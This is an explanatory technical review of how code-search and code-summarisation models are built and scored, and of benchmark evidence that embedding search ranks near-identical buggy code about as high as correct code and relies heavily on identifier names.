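# Code search and code summarisation models: plausible errors that standard metrics miss

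## How do code-search and code-summarisation models work, and how are they scored?

Code search means finding existing code that answers a query. In code summarisation, a model receives a piece of code, usually a single function, and describes it in plain language. Programmers use search to find where a feature is implemented in a large project, or to find an example worth copying. They use summaries to understand or document code that somebody else wrote. Machine-learning models can do both tasks, and their output goes to people and to coding agents, which are AI systems that edit software largely on their own.

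Both kinds of model can make plausible errors. Suppose a programmer searches for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The search model may retrieve one with the right name and description but a reversed comparison sign, so that it returns the smallest. Given the same function, a summarisation model may produce "Returns the largest number in a list", which matches the name but not what the code does. How these models represent code and what the scores measure affect how easily such errors arise and whether tests detect them.

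### From query to result

*Code Search* (Di Grazia and Pradel, 2022), a survey of 30 years of work, reports that most code-search research concerns free-form queries such as "read file line by line". These queries are easy to type, but their words often differ from the words in the code. A programmer who types "array" may need code in which the array appears only as a pair of square brackets. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function named `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`, which is a reasonable answer to "read JSON data" but shares only the word "JSON" with it, so a keyword engine has little to match.

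Embedding search gets round the problem by comparing numbers instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to text or code so that similar items get similar vectors. Before anyone types a query, the system cuts the code base into functions or chunks and passes each through an encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. In the baseline systems that Husain and colleagues built, the encoder first splits identifiers (the names a programmer gives to functions, variables and types) into their parts, so that `camelCase` becomes "camel" and "case". It computes a vector for each part, then combines these into one vector of 128 numbers for the whole function. The system stores the vectors in an index designed to find nearby vectors quickly.

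When a query arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector in the same space, and the system ranks the stored code by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,c)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_q\cdot\mathbf{e}_c}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_c\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Because each function's vector is computed once, a search over millions of functions requires one new encoding, for the query, and a lookup. However, the model never processes the query and the code together, so the ranking can reflect a detail of what the function does, such as the direction of a comparison sign, only if the function's single vector captures it.

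Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the first results by reading the query and each result together. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes the 128 best candidates from embedding search. For each candidate, it gives a language model the query and the code, and instructs it to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the code meets the query. The probability that the model assigns to "yes" becomes the candidate's new score. This would be far too slow for a whole corpus but is practical for 128 items. The reranker has an advantage over embedding search because it reads the full text of the code rather than comparing a single vector, but it does not execute the code.

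The search results then go to a person or into another model's prompt. In the second case, called retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes its answer with the results as context. *CoIR* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a way to reduce errors in generated code. In a typical case, *PennySynth* (2026), a search model trained on CodeSearchNet data fetches worked examples for a generator that writes quantum-computing programs. The researchers chose this search model over a general-purpose one partly because its average cosine similarity between queries and retrieved examples was higher, at 0.726 against about 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because cosines from different models do not share a scale and a high cosine does not show that the example works.

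It is less clear how much coding agents depend on embedding search. Xue and colleagues list SWE-agent and OpenHands, two widely used agents, among the systems that run on embedding search with reranking. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-Bench*, describe both as relying heavily on command-line exploration: listing directories, searching for exact strings with `grep`, opening files and narrowing down. The *CORE-Bench* account is more specific about what the agents do and is probably more accurate. Findings about embedding models therefore apply directly to search tools and retrieval-augmented systems, but only partly to agents that explore by string matching. However, string matching also finds code by its wording, not its behaviour.

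### What contrastive training rewards

An encoder has to learn which items belong close together, and the standard method is contrastive training. It needs a large supply of matching pairs. The cheapest source is open-source code in which the programmer wrote a docstring, a description next to the function, and the docstring then stands in for a search query. The training program takes a batch of N pairs. For each query it treats the paired function as the right answer and the other N − 1 functions in the batch as wrong ones. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, gives the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, which goes by the name InfoNCE:

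$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i,c_j)/\tau)}$$

Here τ, the temperature, is a constant that sharpens or flattens the differences between similarities. Husain and colleagues used nearly the same formula for training, but with a plain inner product instead of the cosine.

Suppose a batch of three has τ = 0.1, and the right function has a similarity of 0.8 to its query while the other two have 0.3 and 0.1. The fraction is 0.992 and the loss is 0.008, so the model learns almost nothing from this query. A near-clone is code that is almost identical to a correct implementation but behaves differently. If one with a similarity of 0.79 replaces the last function, the fraction drops to 0.52, the loss rises to 0.65, and training pushes the near-clone and the right function apart.

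Few batches contain a near-clone, though. Functions drawn at random from thousands of projects mostly concern different subjects, so a model can bring the loss close to zero by telling subjects apart. Husain and colleagues also removed near-duplicate functions from their corpus. This was a sensible way to guard against copied and auto-generated code, but it probably also removed many of the pairs from which a model could have learned that one changed character matters.

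Developers use the rest of the batch as wrong answers to save memory. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that this supplies many wrong answers without encoding a separate set for every query, and that performance generally improves as batches grow. However, in a large batch, or one from a narrow field, some of the supposed wrong answers are acceptable, and the loss penalises the model for ranking them high. Developers usually make training harder by adding hard negatives, which are wrong answers chosen for their resemblance to the right one. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives the example of CodeXEmbed, a family of search models trained first on general text retrieval and then on text and code with hard negatives. A hard negative may be a broken version of the right function or just another function on a similar topic,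 depending on how the developers pick it, and only the broken version helps the model learn about correctness.

Encoders have become much larger since 2019. The survey describes a shift towards embedding models built on large language models, and the eleven that Xue and colleagues tested have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. A larger encoder can in principle represent more of what a function does, but training pushes it to do so only where the training pairs require it.

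### From docstring models to general language models

Researchers first applied text-summarisation methods to source code in about 2010 (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024, *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*). Early tools extracted prominent words from the code or filled in templates. Later researchers treated the task as translation from a programming language into English. They began with recurrent networks, and in 2019 they started using the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Pretrained models such as CodeT5 followed, according to the systematic review *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026).

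Researchers trained these smaller models on pairs of functions and comments, often the same pairs used for search. The models learn to produce the comment a programmer would have written for similar code. In CodeSearchNet, these comments are short and mostly state the function's purpose, because Husain and colleagues cut every docstring to its first paragraph, partly to remove detailed discussion of arguments and return values. Training includes no separate check that a comment is accurate, so the models also learn from outdated ones.

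From 2022, general language models became the dominant approach to code summarisation. They need no further training on comments; the user supplies an instruction with the code, and the model writes the summary. Farjana and colleagues express this as S = f(P(C)), where C is the code, P builds the prompt and f is the fixed model. Sun and colleagues compared the instruction "Please generate a short comment in one sentence for the following function" with more elaborate prompts, including one with four worked examples and one that told the model to criticise and revise its first answer. For GPT-3.5, the plain instruction did best overall. Some systems choose the examples by searching for similar code, so a retrieval error can cause an error in the summary.

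A general model can also write several sentences, and the user can ask it to describe what the function does, why it exists, how to call it, how it works inside, or which conditions it guarantees. Earlier work that Sun and colleagues cite found that summaries from large models differ considerably from human references in wording and tend to give more detail. The extra detail is useful to a reader, but it also adds statements that may be false. This makes it harder to achieve factual consistency, the property that every statement in a summary is true of the code it describes.

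### Scores for search

Scoring a search system requires a benchmark, which consists of queries, a body of code, and relevance labels that record which code correctly answers each query. CodeSearchNet (Husain and colleagues) contains about 6 million functions in six programming languages, some 2 million of them with documentation, plus 99 realistic queries with about 4,000 expert judgements of relevance. *CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) pairs queries from Bing search logs with Python functions and provides 20,604 labels. At least three people judged each pair. CoIR (Li and colleagues) combines ten datasets covering eight retrieval tasks and 14 programming languages.

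A search score records where the labelled answer sits in the ranking. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, uses only the position of the first right answer for each of Q queries:

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i}$$

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. A query scores zero if its right answer never appears. If one query's right answer comes first, another's comes fourth and a third's never appears, MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. In one CodeSearchNet test, each docstring served as a query and the system had to find its function among 999 others. The best baseline reached an MRR of 0.70.

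Recall@k is the share of a query's right answers that appear among the first k results, in any order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@k, also takes account of order, by giving less credit to right answers lower down:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

In the simplest version, rel is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and IDCG is the DCG of a perfect ranking. Suppose a query has two right answers and the system ranks them second and fifth. DCG@10 is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂6 = 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. A perfect ranking would put them first and second, giving a DCG of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so nDCG@10 is 1.018/1.631, or 0.62. Recall@10 is 1, since both answers are in the top ten, and Recall@3 is 0.5. Li and colleagues use nDCG@10 as the main score for CoIR.

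These scores are calculated only from the labels and the rank of each result. If a query has one labelled answer and it comes second, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 and the nDCG is 0.63, whether the item above it is an equally good function without a label, something irrelevant, or a near-clone with a bug. If the labelled code is itself faulty, the system still gets full marks for ranking it first. Labels usually come from pairing a function with its own docstring or from people reading the code, and Husain and colleagues told their annotators that they need not be "absolutely certain about the correctness of the code". Xue and colleagues instead ran candidate programs against tests and built their labels from the outcomes. The formulas stay the same, but the labels then contain information about how the code behaves.

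### Scores for summaries

Summaries are usually scored with an overlap metric, which measures how closely a generated summary resembles a reference summary, the human-written description of the same code. Like the search formulas, overlap metrics can be computed without running the code, and most don't use the code at all.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated phrase earns credit only as often as the reference contains it. The score combines the four precisions with a brevity penalty, BP:

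$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac{1}{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

where c is the length of the summary and r that of the reference. Without the penalty, a four-word summary could score perfectly by matching any four consecutive words of a much longer reference. Every word in the count weighs the same, "not" included.

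A one-line summary often shares no run of four words with its reference. That makes p₄ zero, and with it the whole BLEU score, so programmers have added corrections. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) lists six versions of BLEU in use for code summaries. One adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of the precisions for longer n-grams only, another does so for all n-grams, and a third pools the counts over a whole test set before dividing. The same summaries can therefore get different scores in different papers, and comparing those scores means little unless the papers used the same version.

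ROUGE-L replaces fixed-length runs of words with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision P is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the summary, and recall R is its length divided by the length of the reference. ROUGE-L combines the two, commonly as 2PR/(P + R). *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) gives the example of the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" correctly scores lower, but it still gets 0.5 even though it reverses who killed whom.

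Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, loosened the matching of single words, so that a word can match another with the same stem or the same meaning. In the form that Wu and colleagues give, the score is

$$\mathrm{METEOR}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tfrac{m}{u}\big)^3\Big)$$

where u is the number of matched words and m the number of unbroken chunks they form. The first factor favours recall, so leaving out something in the reference costs more than adding something extra. The second lowers the score when the matched words are scattered or in a different order.

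*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares words by their embeddings in context instead of requiring exact matches. It pairs each word of the summary with the most similar word of the reference and averages the similarities to get precision. To get recall, it pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the summary and averages again. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. This gives fair credit to a paraphrase that BLEU would mark down. Its developers tested it on the output of 363 machine-translation and image-captioning systems, which doesn't establish how well it works on code comments.

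One measure that does use the code is c_coeff, which *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) describes as the percentage of words in a summary that match words in the code, allowing for a difference of one character. It needs no reference summary. But the English-like words in code are mostly identifiers, so a summary that repeats a misleading function name scores well.

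## Does code search rank correct code above nearly identical wrong code?

The programmers who graded search results for CodeSearchNet in 2019 noticed that some functions did the reverse of what the query described. Husain and colleagues list this as a common problem and give the example of the query "convert int to string", which returned `stringToInt`, a function whose name has the same two types in the opposite order. This evidence is informal because it comes from the annotators' comments and nobody counted the cases.

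Readers can spot the mistake in `stringToInt` from its name, but a near-clone is harder to catch because its name, structure and almost every character match the correct code. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) is the most controlled test so far of whether embedding search can distinguish correct code from near-clones. With up to four near-clones of each correct function in the pool, the best model ranks the correct one first for 33% of queries. Ordering the five functions at random would put the correct one first about 20% of the time, and most of the models do worse than that.

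### A test with planted bugs

ExecRetrieval consists of 939 Python tasks in ten areas, such as geometry, date handling and string processing. Each task has a plain-language query, one correct implementation and four buggy variants (one task has only three). The variants are mutations, meaning copies of the correct code with small deliberate edits that change what it does. For every query, a search system ranks the combined pool of 4,694 functions from all the tasks.

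One task is to find the smallest power of two greater than or equal to a given positive integer. The correct function subtracts 1 from the number, sets every binary digit after the leading 1 to 1, and then adds 1, so an input of 5 gives 8. One variant subtracts 1 in the last step instead of adding it, and returns 6. Another subtracts 2 at the start instead of 1. A third changes the opening check from `n < 2` to `n <= 2`, and the last deletes that check.

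Language models wrote nearly all of this material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the tasks, and GPT-5.4 wrote the code, the bugs and seven to ten tests per task. Kapoor and Khan allowed only six kinds of edit: off-by-one errors, off-by-one errors at a boundary, wrong operators, wrong comparisons, swapped arguments and missing checks for special cases. Looser requests had failed in earlier attempts. When they asked Claude Sonnet models for buggy code without this limit, 127 of 400 functions were correct, and in 40 of those cases the model wrote in its own note on the bug that the code was correct.

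The researchers then ran all the code against the tests. Every correct implementation passes all its tests, and every variant fails at least one, nearly always by returning a wrong value rather than crashing. They also confirmed that no function in the pool shares a name with another task's target, so a variant cannot pass a different task's tests by accident. These checks make the labels far more reliable than human judgements of relevance.

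The labels' accuracy still depends on the tests, and some tests use inputs the query doesn't cover. In the power-of-two task, deleting the opening check changes the result only for zero and negative numbers. The query concerns positive integers, but one test uses zero, so the variant without the check is labelled wrong. This probably has little effect on the overall result, because variants with missing checks make up 9% of the total and the models misrank them less often than variants with any other kind of bug.

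### What the systems ranked first

The main score is exec@k, the share of queries for which at least one of the first k results passes the query's tests. Kapoor and Khan calculated it for 23 embedding configurations, each with the settings its provider recommends, and for BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the keywords they share with the query. These are six of the 24 systems:

| System | exec@1 | exec@3 | exec@5 | exec@10 | nDCG@10 |
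|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.331 | 0.823 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.688 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 0.329 | 0.889 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| Mistral Embed | 0.224 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.984 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.214 | 0.784 | 0.979 | 0.997 | 0.627 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.113 | 0.701 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.558 |
| BM25 | 0.058 | 0.234 | 0.328 | 0.422 | 0.228 |

The exec@10 of 1.00 is easy to achieve because each task has only five related functions in the pool. A system that found all five and ranked them in random order would get an exec@5 of 1.00, an exec@3 of 0.60 and an exec@1 of 0.20. Its nDCG@10 would average 0.59, because the correct function would be equally likely to land in each of the first five places. Gemini Embedding 2's 0.688 is a modest improvement on that.

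When the leading systems rank the wrong code first, it is almost always a planted buggy variant of the function that the query describes. This is true of 624 of the 628 first-place errors by Gemini Embedding 2 (99.4%). The share is 98.1% for Gemini Embedding 001, 97.3% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 91.5% for Mistral Embed.

The task `lowest_set_bit`, which concerns the rightmost 1 in a number's binary form, shows how the scores treat such an error. Gemini Embedding 2 puts three buggy variants first, the correct function fourth and the remaining variant fifth. With the correct function as the only right answer, the scores for this query are

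$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{1}{4}=0.25,\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@}10=\frac{1/\log_2 5}{1/\log_2 2}=0.431$$

where RR is the reciprocal rank, the query's contribution to MRR. Exec@1 and exec@3 are 0, while exec@5 and exec@10 are 1. If somebody deleted the four variants from the pool, the correct function would move up to first place and every one of these scores would be 1. The model and its vectors would be exactly the same. A benchmark whose pool has no near-clones therefore gives full marks for this query to a model that prefers three broken versions of the function.

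A bigger model is not clearly better at ranking correct code first. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 is not detectably better than the 4-billion one. The two Google models are tied on exec@1, but the older one more often ranks the correct function in the top three, which matters to a team that passes three results to a language model. On 88 of the tasks, no system ranks correct code first, and on the median task, 21 of the 24 systems fail to do so.

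### Why the vectors barely differ

To find the cause, Kapoor and Khan subtracted the cosine similarity of the highest-scoring variant from that of the correct function for each query. The median difference is about −0.002 for both Gemini Embedding 2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. At least one variant scores higher than the correct function in 66.8% of queries with the Gemini model and 78.4% with the Qwen3 model.

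This result compares the correct function with the highest-ranked of four buggy variants, so it does not show that the models prefer buggy code. If the order were random, at least one variant would rank above the correct function 80% of the time. The Qwen3 model is therefore close to random, and the Gemini model is somewhat better. A fairer test compares the correct function with one variant at a time. Across all 23 configurations, in 44.3% of about 86,000 such comparisons, the variant's similarity is at least as high as the correct function's, so the models favour correct code only slightly.

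In 18 of the 23 configurations, exec@1 is below the 0.20 expected from a random order. This is partly because weaker models rank unrelated functions first for some queries. The rest is probably because each variant is the correct function plus one edit, which moves the vector slightly towards the query or slightly away from it. The correct function's similarity therefore tends to lie in the middle of the group, but to come first it must be more similar to the query than all four variants. If it ranked above each variant with a probability of 0.557, independently of the others, it would come first only 0.557⁴ of the time, or about 10%. The average exec@1 over the 23 configurations is 13%.

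The kind of bug makes little difference. A variant with a missing check scores at least as high as the correct function in 39.3% of comparisons, and one with a wrong comparison sign does so in 48.0%. The other four kinds fall in between.

The size of the edit hardly matters either. About half of the mutations change a single character, and the models get 43.4% of these comparisons wrong. The error rate is 46.4% for edits of 2–5 characters, 47.5% for 6–20 and 39.5% for longer edits, most of which delete a check. Kapoor and Khan also tested four smaller open models on functions with up to four bugs. These models were wrong 49.0% of the time with one bug and 47.6% with four, a difference that could be due to chance.

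The vectors probably do move when the code changes, but in a direction that has little to do with whether the code still does what the query describes. The results for edit size suggest that the main problem is not a failure to register one-character changes, because larger edits and multiple bugs would then be much easier to detect. The experiment with combined bugs did not include the leading Google models, so this explanation is less certain for them.

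Contrastive training helps explain why, because its batches seldom contain nearly identical functions. It therefore mostly teaches a model to distinguish code on different subjects. The four leading systems do this well, ranking the correct function first for 93–99% of queries when every planted variant is removed.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, give some direct evidence that the training pairs matter. They had GPT models rewrite programs to change their function while keeping a similar style and structure, and confirmed the change with tests. They then checked whether an embedding model gave the original and the look-alike a similarity below 0.6, the cut-off for treating two programs as equivalent. BGE-M3, an open embedding model, almost never did. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0025. Training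 on an ordinary collection of programs grouped by task raised the score to 0.15, and training on a collection that included look-alikes raised it to 0.74.

An embedding can therefore hold more information about behaviour than standard training gives it. However, the jump from 0.0025 to 0.74 probably exaggerates how much search would improve. A model that gives all code a high similarity fails a test with a fixed cut-off even if it ranks the programs in the right order. The same procedure also produced the look-alikes for both training and testing. Li, Chen and colleagues adapted a different model to a separate code-to-code search task. Adding their data then raised its accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.4%.

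### How often does a real search face this choice?

The main objection to ExecRetrieval is that Kapoor and Khan put the near-clones there themselves. Four broken copies of every function would be an odd thing to find in a real code base. To see how much this matters, the researchers recalculated exec@1 with fewer variants per query, averaging over every possible choice of which ones to keep:

| Variants kept per query | Gemini Embedding 2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | Mistral Embed | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
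|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| One | 0.678 | 0.718 | 0.615 | 0.613 |
| Two | 0.507 | 0.541 | 0.425 | 0.409 |
| Three | 0.402 | 0.418 | 0.304 | 0.290 |
| All | 0.331 | 0.329 | 0.224 | 0.214 |

Adding one nearly identical wrong function lowers the best system's score from 0.993 to 0.678. Across all 23 configurations, this addition lowers the original score by 27% to 49%. Choosing between the two functions at random would lower it by 50%, so the worst configurations do barely better than chance, and the best pick the correct function about seven times in ten.

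This addresses the objection that four variants are too many. It can't show how often a real search has even one near-clone among its candidates, and Kapoor and Khan say nobody has measured this. Measuring it would require tests for ordinary code, most of which has none.

Studies of code clones make it plausible that a search corpus would contain both correct code and nearly identical wrong code. Lopes and colleagues (2017) found that 70% of the code on GitHub consists of file-level clones of earlier files. Juergens and colleagues (2009) found that 52% of groups of cloned code contained copies that programmers had changed inconsistently, and Wagner and colleagues (2016) repeated the finding on three more industrial systems. Richter and Wehrheim (2022) collected single-statement bug fixes from Python projects. With duplicates removed, their data contain nearly a million versions of code from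 just before a fix.

The clone studies show that near-clones exist in large numbers, but they don't measure how often near-clones compete for first place in a search. Whole-file copies mostly share the same bugs and the same correct lines, so it usually makes no difference which copy a search returns. An inconsistent change may be a deliberate adaptation to a new setting. Code from before a fix turns up only if the search index covers a project's history.

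The risk must therefore depend heavily on what a team indexes. Kapoor and Khan suggest four places where near-clones are likely: stores of an agent's failed attempts, collections of generated solutions to the same task, large repositories with utilities that programmers copied and then changed, and indexes of old commits. In the first two, nearly every search would involve choosing between near-clones. This would happen much less often in searches over the current version of a small, well-kept project, so the figures for a pool without variants are probably the better guide there.

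### Buggy, slow, insecure and outdated code

A related objection is that mechanical edits may be harder, or easier, to detect than the mistakes people make. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check. Its benchmark draws 42,725 queries and 134,907 pieces of code in 11 programming languages from existing collections, which include contest submissions, database queries, bug fixes and security patches. Each query comes with good code and with code known to be buggy, slow, insecure or reliant on a deprecated API (a library function that the library's developers advise against using). More than half of the queries concern deprecated functions, and all of those queries are in Python.

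Their main measure is pairwise preference accuracy, or PPA. For a query with a set P of good results and a set N of flawed ones, it is the share of good–flawed pairs in which the good result has the higher score:

$$\mathrm{PPA}=\frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{n\in N}\mathbb{1}\big(s(p)>s(n)\big)$$

Here s is the similarity to the query, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the good results score 0.82 and 0.74 and the flawed ones score 0.80 and 0.70, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so PPA is 75%. Random scores give 50%. Unrelated code doesn't enter the formula, so a model gets no credit for finding code on the right subject.

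The table gives PPA in percent for three of the 23 search models in the study. Voyage-code-3 is a commercial model built for code search.

| Flaw | Where the code comes from | Voyage-code-3 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | Contest submissions | 59.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
| Buggy | Java projects (Defects4J) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| Slow | Contest submissions | 51.3 | 47.8 | 37.2 |
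| Slow | SQL database queries | 68.9 | 74.0 | 69.8 |
| Insecure | GitHub commits (SafeCoder) | 57.5 | 47.6 | 51.1 |
| Insecure | Published vulnerabilities (CVEFixes) | 69.6 | 64.5 | 56.8 |
| Deprecated | Python projects (DepreAPI) | 57.3 | 53.4 | 17.7 |

Voyage-code-3 is the only model that beats 50% on all seven datasets, though only barely on slow contest programs. It ranks correct contest submissions above failed ones 59.6% of the time. On Defects4J, which pairs real bugs in Java code with their repaired versions, it ranks the repaired code higher 68.2% of the time. Gemini Embedding 2 scores about the same against one planted variant in ExecRetrieval. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models and programming languages differ, but it gives no sign that planted bugs are unusually hard.

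The higher scores in the table, for Defects4J and CVEFixes, may be inflated. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarise the repaired code and used the summaries as queries, which may therefore resemble the repaired code slightly more than the faulty code. The contest queries are the original problem statements, which were not written from either program, and the scores there are lower.

BM25's 17.7% on deprecated code probably overstates its preference for outdated functions, because the metric counts ties as failures. The queries leave out the names of both library functions, and the two versions of the code are otherwise nearly identical, so a keyword formula like BM25 often has no basis for ranking one above the other.

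A model can get a high nDCG without reliably ranking correct code above nearly identical wrong code. Suppose a model always puts a secure function and its insecure twin in the top two places, but in random order. If only the secure version counts as right, the model's nDCG averages (1 + 0.63)/2, or about 0.82. Voyage-code-3 scores almost exactly that on SafeCoder, with a PPA of 57.5%. Geng and colleagues found that nDCG and PPA correlate strongly across models on buggy contest code and on CVEFixes, but only weakly on SafeCoder and deprecated code.

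Some search models accept an instruction along with the query. The researchers compared "Please retrieve the correct code", "Please retrieve the buggy code" and no instruction, and the scores hardly changed. Training the models on good and flawed code together worked much better. *SynH-Rank* (2026) finds that current rerankers are also weak at telling apart code by speed, memory use and maintainability.

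### Tests by other researchers

Kitanidis and Hunter, in *pydra*, reached a similar conclusion with a separate dataset. They generated harmless rewrites and buggy variants of each of about 9,000 Python examples. The embedding models they tested were poor at ranking the correct variants above the incorrect ones, which they attribute to the models' reliance on shared words and code length. Harmless rewrites can change more of the text than a bug does, so a model that relies on surface similarity should rank the buggy variant higher. In this way, the test is harder than ExecRetrieval.

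Several studies report very high similarities between faulty and repaired code, but these are weaker evidence than they look. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) found high cosines between buggy and correct fragments. For CodeBERT, an older code model, *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) gives an average cosine of 0.9988 between vulnerable functions and their patched versions. But *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* (2026) points out that the vectors of such models tend to bunch together, so even unrelated items have high cosines. The results of Li, Chen and colleagues support this. With a cut-off of 0.5, CodeBERT treated nearly all pairs of programs as equivalent, but only 13% of the pairs it accepted were. Because unrelated programs also score high, only a comparison of rankings can show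 whether the small differences between faulty and repaired code are useful.

A different distance measure is unlikely to fix the ranking. *Exploring Semantic Stability Across Reviews in the Linux Kernel* cites an experiment in which Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two vectors, separated code of opposite meaning 24–66% better than cosine did. But most modern search systems first scale every vector to length 1, as 22 of the 23 configurations in ExecRetrieval do. The squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so both measures rank results identically.

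Xue and colleagues ran the most realistic test of recent models, using naturally occurring errors. They had Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve contest problems in five languages and kept both the correct and the failed programs in the search pool. For each of eleven embedding models, they examined the queries whose top ten results included both a correct and a failed program. When the query was a text description, a failed program outranked the best correct one in more than 55% of these queries for every model. When the query was a program and the model had to find its equivalent in another language, the rate ranged from 43% to 59%.

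These percentages do not necessarily mean that the models favour failed code. Only 31% of the generated programs pass their tests, so even a random order would often put a failed one on top. But the models offer little protection from failed code, and a better model can make the problem more visible. Gemini Embedding 2, the strongest of the eleven overall, has a rate of 64% on text queries, partly because it is good at finding programs for the right problem. It brings an average of 2.1 failed attempts into the first ten results, compared with 1.3 for the weaker Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

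## Does code search respond to what code does or to what it is named?

A near-clone keeps a function's names and changes its behaviour, but researchers can also run the reverse test and change only the names. For example, `total = price * quantity` and `var_a = var_b * var_c` perform the same calculation. A search system that ranked code only by what it does would rank a function the same before and after renaming. In nearly every published test, however, renaming makes the right function harder to find.

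Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, studied models that predict a Java method's name from its body. When they renamed one variable from `other` to `var0`, the prediction of a model called code2vec changed from `compareTo` to `getCount`. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, tested code search. They replaced the names in CodeSearchNet functions with random strings and retrained GraphCodeBERT, an encoder from 2021, on the result. Its MRR for Java fell from 70 to 17. (Most of these studies multiply MRR by 100, so 70 means 0.70.) Renaming only the variables lowered MRR by 3 points, and renaming only the functions in their definitions lowered it by about 9. The remaining names can apparently compensate for the missing ones, since the large drop comes only when all the names are replaced.

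### Search without the names

The benchmark *CLARC* applies this test to recent search models. It contains 1,245 C and C++ functions from 45 popular GitHub projects, each paired with a query, and every function compiles. Of these, 526 use only the standard library, 469 use types defined in the project (such as a record with named fields), and 250 call other functions in the project, known as helpers.

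Two language models, o3-mini and Grok 4, wrote the queries. They were instructed to describe what each function does without mentioning its name or variables. Experienced software engineers also described 125 functions in each group, and three doctoral students graded both sets of descriptions without knowing which was which. The models' descriptions scored at least as well as the engineers'. The best search model, Voyage-code-3, performed about equally well with either set. On functions with project-defined types, its MRR was 92.1 with the models' queries and 91.9 with the engineers'.

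Each function comes in several versions. One has neutral placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b`. Another has random strings, and the researchers averaged the results over ten different sets of them. This table gives the MRR for the first two groups of functions:

| System | Standard library: names kept | Neutral | Random | Project types: names kept | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
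| Voyage-code-3 | 86.9 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| OASIS | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.7 | 88.3 | 68.9 | 60.2 |
| Nomic Embed Code | 86.2 | 84.0 | 72.8 | 91.6 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 80.2 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 81.7 | 37.1 | 27.6 |
| CodeT5+ | 58.8 | 40.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 | 15.7 | 11.3 |
| BM25 | 8.2 | – | – | 14.6 | – | – |

Every embedding model scores lower when names are randomised, but some lose far more than others. On functions with project-defined types, random names lower Voyage-code-3's score from 92.1 to 69.4 and that of OpenAI's model from 81.7 to 27.6. The gap between them grows from about 10 points to about 42. An ordinary benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on names.

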